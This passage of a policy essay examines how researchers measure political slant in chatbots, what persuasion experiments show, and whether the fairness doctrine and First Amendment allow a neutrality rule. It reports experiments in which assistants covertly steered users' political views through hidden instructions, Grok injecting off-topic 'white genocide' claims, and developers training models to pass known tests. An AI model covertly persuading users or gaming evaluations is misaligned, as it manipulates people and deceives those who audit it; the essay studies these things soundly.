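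Landing in the middle is weaker evidence of neutrality than it sounds, because a model that sided with the left on half the issues and the right on the other half would also land there on average. The middle of Swedish politics also differs from the middle of American politics, so this result does not contradict the American raters.

Most audits use fresh accounts, which miss anything a chatbot has learned about its user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study that used people's own accounts instead. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers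 moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. These results are preliminary and the effect is small, but it is in the same direction as the mirroring Timoneda found in scripted conversations about abortion.

AI judges are a weak point in much of this work. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles, and the models often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They recognised only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Unlike a standalone score, the Princeton comparison has some protection against such errors, because the same judges rated answers from both settings and a constant error would cancel out.

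Grok's results are the hardest to reconcile. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's paired prompts. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports later ratings of models released up to late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning. A year later Grok 4.7 was picking Republicans, and Grok was the outlier in Sweden. xAI may have changed the model between tests, or the methods may give different results for the same model. Finding out would require running all four methods on the same version.

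### A hundred pairs

Suppose a regulator tests three models on 100 paired prompts. Each model gives both sides comparable help in 90 pairs and clearly better help to one side in the other 10.

| Model | Comparable help | Better help for the left | Better help for the right | Even-handedness | Net slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 to the left |
| B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 10 to the right |
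| C | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90% | None |

The even-handedness score doesn't distinguish between these models, although conservatives have reason to complain about A and liberals about B, while either side could complain about C only that its work is uneven. The regulator therefore needs to record which side got the worse answer in each pair, and to test enough pairs to separate slant from chance. If a model's ten failures were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. A split of 10 to 0 would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the slants of A and B are probably real.

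Suppose that in 20 of the 100 pairs, the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, one user asks what research shows that childhood vaccines cause autism, and another asks what research shows that they don't. An honest model can give the first user little evidence and the second a great deal. If the grader looks for equal strength of evidence, as Anthropic's does, the model fails this pair. It fails the other 19 for the same reason, so it can score at most 80%. A model that overstated the weaker case in all 20 pairs to make it look as strong as the other could score 100%.

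The honest model can also appear to lean left or right. If the evidence favours a claim popular on the left in 14 of the 20 pairs and one popular on the right in 6, the model's net slant is 8 to the left. A different choice of facts could make the same model look right-wing. Asking only about values, as Stray and colleagues did, avoids this problem but would miss a model that distorts facts for political reasons.

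### Preferences and the handling of evidence

David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have tried to solve this problem by measuring two things separately. Their framework, which Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* sets out, gives each model a score for viewpoint preferences (VP) and another for epistemic integrity (EI). VP measures how far the model favours certain viewpoints, people or institutions, whether or not the facts justify it. EI measures how well the model handles evidence: whether it tests claims impartially, represents each side's arguments accurately, recalls facts correctly and makes well-calibrated forecasts. They then define ideological bias as

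IB = VP × (1 − EI).

Suppose one model has a strong preference of 0.6 and an EI of 0.9, so its bias is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Another has a mild preference of 0.2 and an EI of 0.5, so its bias is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The second model counts as more biased because its preference depends less on the evidence. The honest model in the vaccine example would have a low bias score because its EI would be high.

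The formula works better for disputes about facts than for disputes about values. Bias is zero whenever EI is 1, whatever the model prefers, so a model could handle every study of rent caps flawlessly, argue for the cap in every answer, and still get a bias score of zero. A model with no preferences also gets a bias score of zero however badly it reasons, although its separate EI score would reveal the bad reasoning.

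Rozado and Tetlock's 2026 paper, *Beyond Viewpoint Affinity*, tests how thirty models handle evidence. It uses "turnabout tests", which give a model the same material twice, changing only the political cues, to see whether its verdict changes. In one group of experiments, the models judged items such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, while the researchers varied the politics of the person behind them. On average, models favoured the left only modestly, and more capable models did so less. In the other group, the evidence itself was framed politically, such as a study whose result pleased one side. The lean to the left was larger in these experiments, and it was no smaller in more capable models.

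The first group of experiments is the cleaner test, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In the second, a change of verdict can be justified. A careful reader looks harder at a study whose conclusion contradicts a large body of earlier work, so if that work favours one side, even an ideal judge would treat the two versions differently. This could explain some of the asymmetry, but probably not all of it, since instructions to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the measured bias. Centrist prompts, prompts stressing rigour, and more reasoning effort also reduced the bias, but none of these removed it. Rozado and Tetlock plan to give selected tasks to people as well, which would show whether models are more or less consistent than humans.

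### What a regulator could enforce

A regulator could reasonably enforce a narrow rule against unequal help on questions of value. The regulator would specify the model version, system prompt and search setting, use many paired prompts, and record which side got the worse answer. If a model refused 30% of requests to write leaflets for landlords and 2% of those for tenants, human reviewers could read the answers and confirm the problem. The regulator would have to keep the prompts secret, because any developer that has seen them can train a model to pass. OpenAI built its own evaluation to train its models as well as test them.

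A minimum score would be harder to defend. If the law had required 90% on Anthropic's test, GPT-5 would have failed by one point, and OpenAI could have objected that its model ran without a system prompt while Claude had one that asked for even-handedness. Random disagreements between graders mostly cancel out over 1,350 pairs, but a disagreement over whether polite evasion counts as help does not, and a developer near the threshold would contest that too.

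A passing result would also cover less than it seemed to. Anthropic does not require businesses that use its API to follow its even-handedness standards. Memory can shift the answers an individual user gets, and a developer can edit its own system prompt the day after the test. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuing monitoring, partly so that the public can have a say in how AI affects politics. For a regulator, this would mean repeatedly testing the products people actually use.

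None of these tests can prove that a developer intended a slant, so they are not enough on their own to enforce the rule about intent in Executive Order 14319. Convovo's figures, for example, could reflect what the developers wanted, what the models learned from their training text, or what a search engine returned that day.

Rozado and Tetlock point out that the order also doesn't specify how to measure truth and neutrality, or what to do when they conflict. A regulator using paired prompts on factual questions would first have to decide which facts are settled. Turnabout tests on proofs, code or CVs avoid that decision, because only the political label on the material changes. A regulator could require this consistency without taking a position on any political controversy, but the requirement would not catch a model that was wrong about vaccines no matter who asked.

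## Why require neutrality, and why leave it to developers?

Whether the law should forbid slant in a model is a separate question from whether slant can be tested. Supporters of a neutrality requirement argue that frontier developers have gained an influence over public opinion that nobody voted to give them. Opponents reply that a requirement would hand that influence to whichever politicians hold office. The strength of these arguments depends largely on how much chatbots change political views, and on how a similar rule worked when the United States applied it to broadcasters.

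### The case for a requirement

A frontier developer can change what millions of people read by editing one system prompt, whereas a newspaper's slant reaches only its own readers, who usually know its politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives the example of Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to spot, but a company could slant its model's answers more subtly.

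The usual reply is that users can switch to another model. *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that competing developers already supply a range of outlooks, and that a model will lose users if its bias alienates them. The evidence for that range is mixed. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took 883 political questions that people had put to ChatGPT and gave them to five models from other companies. Three AI judges then labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. All five models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by margins from 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges agreed with each other only modestly, but these results suggest that users could choose how far left a model leaned and had little political choice beyond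 that. Convovo's later test, in which Grok picked Republicans and GPT picked Democrats, suggests that the choice has since widened.

Supporters also argue that people expect a chatbot to be a tool, so they aren't on guard against advocacy. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to learn about obscure political topics from a chatbot. About 81% of the opening questions were "What is" followed by the topic, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

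Warning people that a chatbot may be biased might put them on guard without any rule about its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a chatbot was 28% less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their party. But the chatbot in that experiment was correcting misconceptions, so the warning also made people less willing to accept the truth.

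In The Blaze's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (2026), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that developers' assumptions will spread into education, hiring and government without a vote as institutions adopt their models. A school's essay marker, a company's CV screener and a council's help desk could all carry one developer's values. This is a good reason for public oversight, but not necessarily for a neutrality rule. Kendal himself was defending a Utah bill that would make developers disclose serious risks. Schools and councils can also set conditions on the models they buy without regulating what everyone else uses.

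### Do chatbots change political views?

When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people, it usually succeeds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people about 12 points towards the position it argued for, and Grok 3 moved them about 9, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling a model to use many facts and pieces of evidence worked best. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

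Much of the effect fades. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These experiments measure open argument, but the case for regulation rests mainly on slant that users don't notice. In a second task, Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked the same 299 people to act as a mayor and divide money among four public services, with advice from a chatbot. Some participants got a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education funding by 5.7 points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced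 just as much. The sample was small and the model is very old, but the experiment shows that hidden instructions can shift people's decisions against their own politics.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the effects of hidden instructions with those of a model's ordinary leanings. In their experiment, 1,523 Americans discussed gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with chatbots for three minutes per topic. Some chatbots were told to argue for one side, while others ran on the same models and were told only to stay on topic. The chatbots told to argue moved people towards their side by 10.6 percentage points more than the others did. The others had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out effects as large as the minimum they had set in advance as meaningful. Although a single short conversation can't show what years of use would do, this result supports a rule against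 deliberate steering much better than a rule against every measurable lean.

Velez and colleagues tested steering in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built their own AI assistant, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an unmodified assistant throughout, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

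Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, those effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that basic income rarely came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people who had a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many such conversations as people whose chats offered the fewest, yet their attitudes moved no further. The researchers suggest that a brief mention in a chat about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

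A small effect could still decide a close vote. If half the voters in the town with the rent ballot used such an assistant, a one-point shift among them would add half a point to the "yes" vote, enough to turn 49.6% into a majority. But the one-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The experiment may overstate the danger, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It may also understate the danger, because a determined company could make its assistant argue harder, or train the model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt. Arguing harder would carry a commercial risk, since users rated even this restrained assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

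A chatbot can also influence people who never discuss politics with it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers sounded more opinionated in those paragraphs. The writers objected to many such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. If many people in a town drafted letters this way, the town might seem more divided than it is, and experiments on conversations with chatbots wouldn't measure this effect.

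Some critics of regulation would not change their minds even if AI's persuasive effects were large. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues, "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful." Newspapers and campaign leaflets are also meant to persuade. This is a strong argument against regulating persuasion itself, but a weaker one against regulating a company that secretly steers a product it sells as impartial.

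### The case against a requirement

Someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and when the government decides, that power can change hands at elections. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, gives an example. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and treated it as possible consumer deception, although any such ranking is a matter of judgement. Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19.

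The best reply is that without a requirement, company executives make the judgment instead, and voters can't replace them. A legislature could also limit officials' discretion by fixing the test in advance and leaving enforcement to the courts. That would help with paired requests for leaflets, but less with factual questions, because the result depends on who picks the questions.

Opponents also expect developers to resort to bland answers. A complaint from the landlords' group could mean months of legal work for a developer, while refusing to write about rent has almost no downside for it. The safest policy would be to refuse both campaigns, which treats them equally but leaves the town's voters with less to read. A regulator could discourage this by counting needless refusals as failures, as OpenAI does in its evaluation. Vague answers would be harder to police because graders disagree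 about them.

Finally, there are values on which few people want neutrality. A chatbot should not help burn down a landlord's office, however sincerely the user believes in the cause. A well-drafted rule can allow such refusals, because refusing to help with violence is neutral between viewpoints as long as the model refuses everyone. Refusal rates may still look unequal. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests from one side call for violence, and 5 of every 1,000 from the other. A model that refuses exactly those requests will refuse one side six times as often. Paired prompts avoid this problem, but they don't settle harder cases, such as a request for a speech praising a movement that some people consider violent and others heroic.

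### The fairness doctrine

The United States once imposed a related duty on radio and television. In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, set out what became known as the fairness doctrine. Stations had to cover important public issues and fairly reflect opposing views, at their own expense if no sponsor would pay. When a station attacked someone's character during such a discussion, it had to notify the person within a week and offer airtime for a reply.

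The leading case began in November 1964, when the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook in a talk on WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. He asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC sided with Cook, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its decision without dissent.

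The Court based its reasoning on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away. It may therefore require those it licenses to share their airtime with views that would otherwise go unheard. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters. The broadcasters warned that the doctrine would lead stations to avoid controversy altogether. The Court called this danger "at best, speculative", but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

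The justices did not know how the complaint had come about. *Chilling the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, recounts that the Democratic Party had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance, monitored Hargis's broadcast and helped Cook to complain. This was part of a campaign that won 1,678 hours of free airtime by the 1964 election. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Richard Nixon's staff then used the doctrine to put pressure on the television networks, while his allies challenged the licences of stations owned by the *Washington Post*. Both parties had therefore abused the rule in the way that opponents of AI neutrality fear.

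The FCC turned against the doctrine in the 1980s. According to the Pew Research Center, the FCC concluded that cable television had eased the scarcity of channels and that the doctrine might be discouraging stations from covering controversial issues. Stations risked complaints and demands for free airtime if they covered a controversy, but were fairly safe if they ignored it. In California, for instance, supporters of a bottle-recycling measure told 500 stations that if they ran the drinks industry's advertisements, they would owe the other side twice as much airtime for free. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements. In 1986 a federal court held that no statute required the doctrine, according to a Justice Department brief. The commissioners voted unanimously to drop it in August 1987, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1987) reported.

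The best evidence on the doctrine's effect comes from what happened next, though it is hard to interpret. Hazlett and Sosa found that the share of American AM radio stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7% in 1987 to 28% in 1995. They conclude that the doctrine had been suppressing such programmes.

Their own figures are a reason for caution, because the doctrine applied equally to FM, where the share rose only from 4.6% in 1975 to 7.4% in 1995. Listeners had been moving to FM for music, so AM stations needed something else to offer, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Repeal probably allowed the talk radio boom without being its only cause. Format counts also don't measure whether listeners heard more than one side. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, says the repeal helped partisan media thrive, above all conservative talk radio.

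### How far the comparison holds

The doctrine's history is most relevant to a vague duty that officials enforce complaint by complaint. Such a duty gives political parties a reason to complain strategically and companies a reason to avoid whatever attracts complaints. Developers would have the same incentives as the radio stations. A government that buys AI models or can open investigations also has leverage over developers, though it is less direct than the power to revoke a station's licence.

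The scarcity argument applies poorly to AI. No government hands out a limited number of permits to train models, so a developer doesn't owe its position to an official decision that kept rivals out. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but that barrier differs from the advantages the Court said established stations had over newcomers, which it attributed to the government's original choice of whom to license. Whether some other reason could justify a neutrality requirement under the Constitution is a separate question.

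Chatbots also differ from broadcasts in that their answers are private. Everyone who tuned in to WGCB could hear the same attack, so Cook's allies could record it and demand a reply. The landlords' group would never see what a chatbot told a tenant, so a right of reply would be nearly useless. But a regulator can put the same thousand questions to a chatbot and measure the pattern, whereas the FCC had to judge broadcasts one dispute at a time. Balance also costs a developer less than it cost a broadcaster, because adding a second paragraph to an answer doesn't use up airtime that could have been sold.

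These differences make the form of the rule important. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, distinguishes rules that require neutrality between viewpoints from rules that require a diversity of viewpoints. It puts the fairness doctrine in the second group and notes that it is now widely seen as a mistake. A law that required every political answer to present opposing views would repeat the FCC's difficulty, because someone would have to decide which views to include. A law that required a model to write equally good leaflets for the tenants and the landlords would mostly avoid that difficulty, because users would choose which views to express.

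## Does the First Amendment allow a neutrality requirement?

The First Amendment probably doesn't allow a general duty on private developers to keep political slant out of their models' answers. The U.S. Supreme Court has usually refused to let governments correct the balance of private speech, and in 2024 a majority applied that view to social media. But the Court has not decided whether a model's answer counts as speech, and some scholars think it doesn't.

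### What the amendment forbids

The First Amendment provides that Congress shall make no law "abridging the freedom of ...". Courts hold state and local governments to the same limit, but not private companies. If ChatGPT writes a better leaflet for tenants than for landlords, OpenAI has not violated anyone's First Amendment rights, just as a newspaper doesn't when it endorses one side. A law requiring OpenAI to make the leaflets equally good would be government action, so OpenAI could challenge it in court under the First Amendment.

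Whether the law survives then depends largely on what it targets. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) considers several hypothetical AI laws. A ban on AI criticism of the president is viewpoint-based, because it targets one opinion and leaves the opposite one alone, and such laws almost always fail. A ban on AI discussing foreign policy is content-based but neutral between opinions, and it would usually fail too. A law that restricts AI for reasons unrelated to what it says, such as privacy, often survives.

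Judges express these differences as levels of scrutiny, which *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) sets out. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest must be important, the law must be substantially related to it, and the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural". If a law doesn't burden speech, judges normally ask only whether it is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and most economic regulation passes that test easily.

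The amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 1943 the Court stopped West Virginia from forcing schoolchildren to salute the flag, because "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics. A neutrality rule could violate this principle if it made developers add arguments they would have left out.

The First Amendment does not protect some categories of speech, including extortion, libel (within limits) and false commercial advertising. Sunstein points out that these categories stay unprotected when AI produces them. Ordinary political slant does not fall into any of them.

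### Making one speaker carry another's views

The closest precedents are cases in which the government ordered someone to carry another person's message. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* printed editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for Florida's legislature. A Florida statute gave candidates the right to a free and equally prominent reply when a newspaper attacked them. The paper refused to print Tornillo's replies, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute. Tornillo's side had argued that a few owners controlled most of the press. The Court took that complaint seriously but held that the state could not respond by telling editors what to print. It reasoned that a compulsory reply takes up space and costs money, and might lead editors to avoid controversy. It added that the statute would intrude on editors'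 judgement even if compliance cost nothing. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Court had allowed a similar duty for broadcasters.

*Hurley* (1995) extended this protection to a speaker with no clear message. The veterans who ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade let in almost anyone who applied, but turned away a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans who wanted to march behind their own banner. Massachusetts courts ruled that an anti-discrimination law required the veterans to admit the group. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the organisers could combine "multifarious voices" without losing their right to choose among them. A developer whose model will argue for either side of a rent cap can therefore claim that it doesn't need a single message to be protected.

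But the Court has also allowed some compelled access:

- In *PruneYard* (1980), California required a shopping centre to let students collect signatures for a petition. The Court allowed this, partly because the centre was open to the public, visitors were unlikely to think that the students spoke for its owner, and the owner could put up signs saying so.
- In *Turner* (1994 and 1997), federal law required cable companies to carry local television stations. The Court agreed that cable companies were speakers, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the duty did not depend on what the stations broadcast. It eventually upheld the law by five votes to four. A cable company controlled the wire into its subscribers' homes and could cut a station off from them.
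- In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), federal law withheld money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court upheld it without dissent, reasoning that a school does not express a view of its own by hosting recruiters.

A neutrality rule for chatbots is partly like these cases. A landlord who asks for a leaflet against the rent cap won't think that OpenAI opposes the cap, just as shoppers didn't think that the mall owner supported the petition. The comparison is weaker when a voter asks which way to vote, because the answer looks like the product's own advice.

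The other features of these cases mostly favour developers. No AI company controls the only wire into a home, and a dissatisfied user can easily switch to a rival chatbot. A duty to carry local stations also applies regardless of what they broadcast, whereas officials enforcing a neutrality rule must read a chatbot's answers and judge their politics.

### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from removing or hiding posts the platforms disliked. The Texas law forbade platforms to discriminate by viewpoint, which made it a neutrality requirement for social media rather than AI. Bangert (2025), in *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, describes how two federal appeals courts disagreed about these laws. One held that a platform expresses its own values when it decides which posts to remove or demote. The other upheld the Texas law,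 reasoning that platforms "exercise virtually no editorial control or judgment" over what they carry.

The Supreme Court's majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) agreed with the first court. It compared a platform's main feed to a newspaper's pages or a parade, and held that a state has no valid interest in "changing the balance of speech" that a platform offers. For this reason, the majority said the Texas law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. This is a serious problem for an AI neutrality statute, since legislators who want one usually say they want to correct a slant.

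The Court did not strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities that the laws covered. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, admits that the passages about feeds were not strictly necessary to the result, but argues that the majority wrote them to guide the lower courts. The majority also limited its analysis to platforms that enforce their own written standards. It set aside feeds that respond only to how users behave, which leaves room to argue about a chatbot that simply mirrors each user's politics.

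Two of the separate opinions questioned whether decisions made by AI are expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, imagined platform owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what counts. She asked whether a human had then made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito noted that even the people who build such systems don't really understand the systems' decisions, and asked whether those decisions were as expressive as human ones. Both justices were discussing software that sorts other people's posts. Their doubts apply more strongly to a chatbot, because it writes sentences that no employee has read.

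Developers have a partial answer, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic do write rules about how their models should discuss politics. If an employee adds "favour tenants" to a system prompt, a person has plainly chosen a point of view. Such a choice is much harder to find if the model learned to favour tenants from its training text and nobody noticed.

Some lower courts have already acted on these doubts. Barthold complains that a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court both relied on Barrett's opinion in 2025 as if she had answered the question she raised. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose took a different approach, treating a platform's decision to block content as protected but not its decision to recommend content, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling. If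 judges applied that distinction to chatbots, a refusal to discuss the rent cap might get more protection than an answer about it.

In 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. As Bangert explains, the justices accepted the government's argument that it wanted to keep the data of 170 million Americans from China, a purpose unrelated to the content of the videos. A legislature that requires political neutrality could hardly make a similar argument, because its purpose concerns the content of a model's answers.

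### Whose speech is a model's answer?

The serious dispute is about whether a model's answer involves the First Amendment rights of the developer, the user, both or neither. Almost nobody argues that today's models have rights of their own. An appeals court rejected a similar claim in 1983, when the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat objected to a business licence. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the judges' reply that Blackie was not a "person".

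In an early paper on the question, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson suggested that a model's answers will often be its creators' speech. Barthold develops this idea, arguing that a developer acts as an editor when it selects training text, sets goals for training and decides what the model should refuse. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Barthold takes the public anger at these pictures as evidence that people saw them as opinions that Google controlled. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also blame a carmaker for bad brakes without thinking that the brakes express an opinion.

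*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) rejects the editor theory. Developers build models that can say almost anything, so most of a model's answers concern subjects its developers have never considered, and many express opinions they would reject. On this view, an answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. The company can't claim the answer as corporate speech either, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

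Salib adds that it is nearly impossible to make a model reliably express one's own thoughts. That may be true across all subjects, but it is too strong a claim for a single political issue. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models argued effectively for whichever side the researchers chose. A developer that steers its model on rent caps therefore has a message and can use the model to convey it.

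Users have First Amendment rights of their own. A landlord who asks a model for a leaflet, edits it and delivers it to people's homes is speaking, even if the model wrote the first draft. EFF makes this point, and so do Mark and Scher in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They expect courts to protect a model's text as a tool that people use. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think users' rights to read and speak probably matter more than creators' rights.

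The right to read matters most, because it applies whether or not the speech has a human author. Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist. As a foreigner outside the country, Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court recognised that the American academics who had invited him had a right to hear him. The academics still lost, because the government has unusual power over its borders. Sunstein concludes that a law that "No bot may speak ill of the president" would violate the rights of the bot's users.

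Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) against the objection that users have a right only to whatever answers remain after the government has regulated developers. In that case, the Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. It reasoned that a seller responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose books it had a right to read. A developer afraid of penalties might similarly cut back its political answers.

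The right to read is a clearer objection to a ban than to a neutrality rule. A ban on criticising the president takes something away from users, whereas a rule that an answer must include the other side's argument gives them more to read. The Court relied on the audience's rights when it upheld the duty on broadcasters in *Red Lion*. Barthold calls that decision a stain on the Court's record and says the government may not decide the right mix of viewpoints. Users can also lose something under a neutrality rule, because someone who wants a blunt recommendation may get two balanced paragraphs instead.

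Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib, arguing that a model only predicts likely words and has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive it. Mandel, by contrast, was a person who intended to communicate. Sunstein's example of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers when shaken, is a good test of this argument. Suppose a law required the toy to answer every question about the president's decisions favourably. The toy has no intentions, but Sunstein's reasoning implies that the law would be unconstitutional, and many people would probably agree.

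If Atkinson and colleagues are right, the First Amendment might not stop Congress from banning all chatbot criticism of the president. Sunstein calls the idea that government could regulate AI speech however it likes "abhorrent". That result doesn't prove the theory wrong, but judges will probably look hard for a way to avoid it. Even people who favour more regulation share the concern. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that much of what developers do is not expressive, but that officials who want to control which viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area.

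Salib's position lies between these views. He argues that an AI's answers are nobody's protected speech, but that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Under his view, judges would apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety and wants to leave room for laws against, for example, answers that help people make weapons, so the argument's implications for political neutrality are incidental.

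A statute could also regulate the model itself, perhaps by requiring balanced training text. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a model's weights are "pure speech" because they encode writing that people selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ starkly from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis would give weaker protection to the algorithms that run the model. Mark and Scher reach roughly the opposite conclusion, that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Legislators therefore can't count on avoiding the First Amendment question by regulating training instead of answers.

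### The Character.AI ruling and later cases

The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech was a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In her view, it had compared chatbots to protected media without showing how they were similar.

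Some reports said the judge had held that AI output is not speech, but she did not go that far. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", and the Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* accurately calls the ruling a "punt". The case later settled without a final answer, as Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes. One trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts. A state court in Georgia has suggested that chatbot output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

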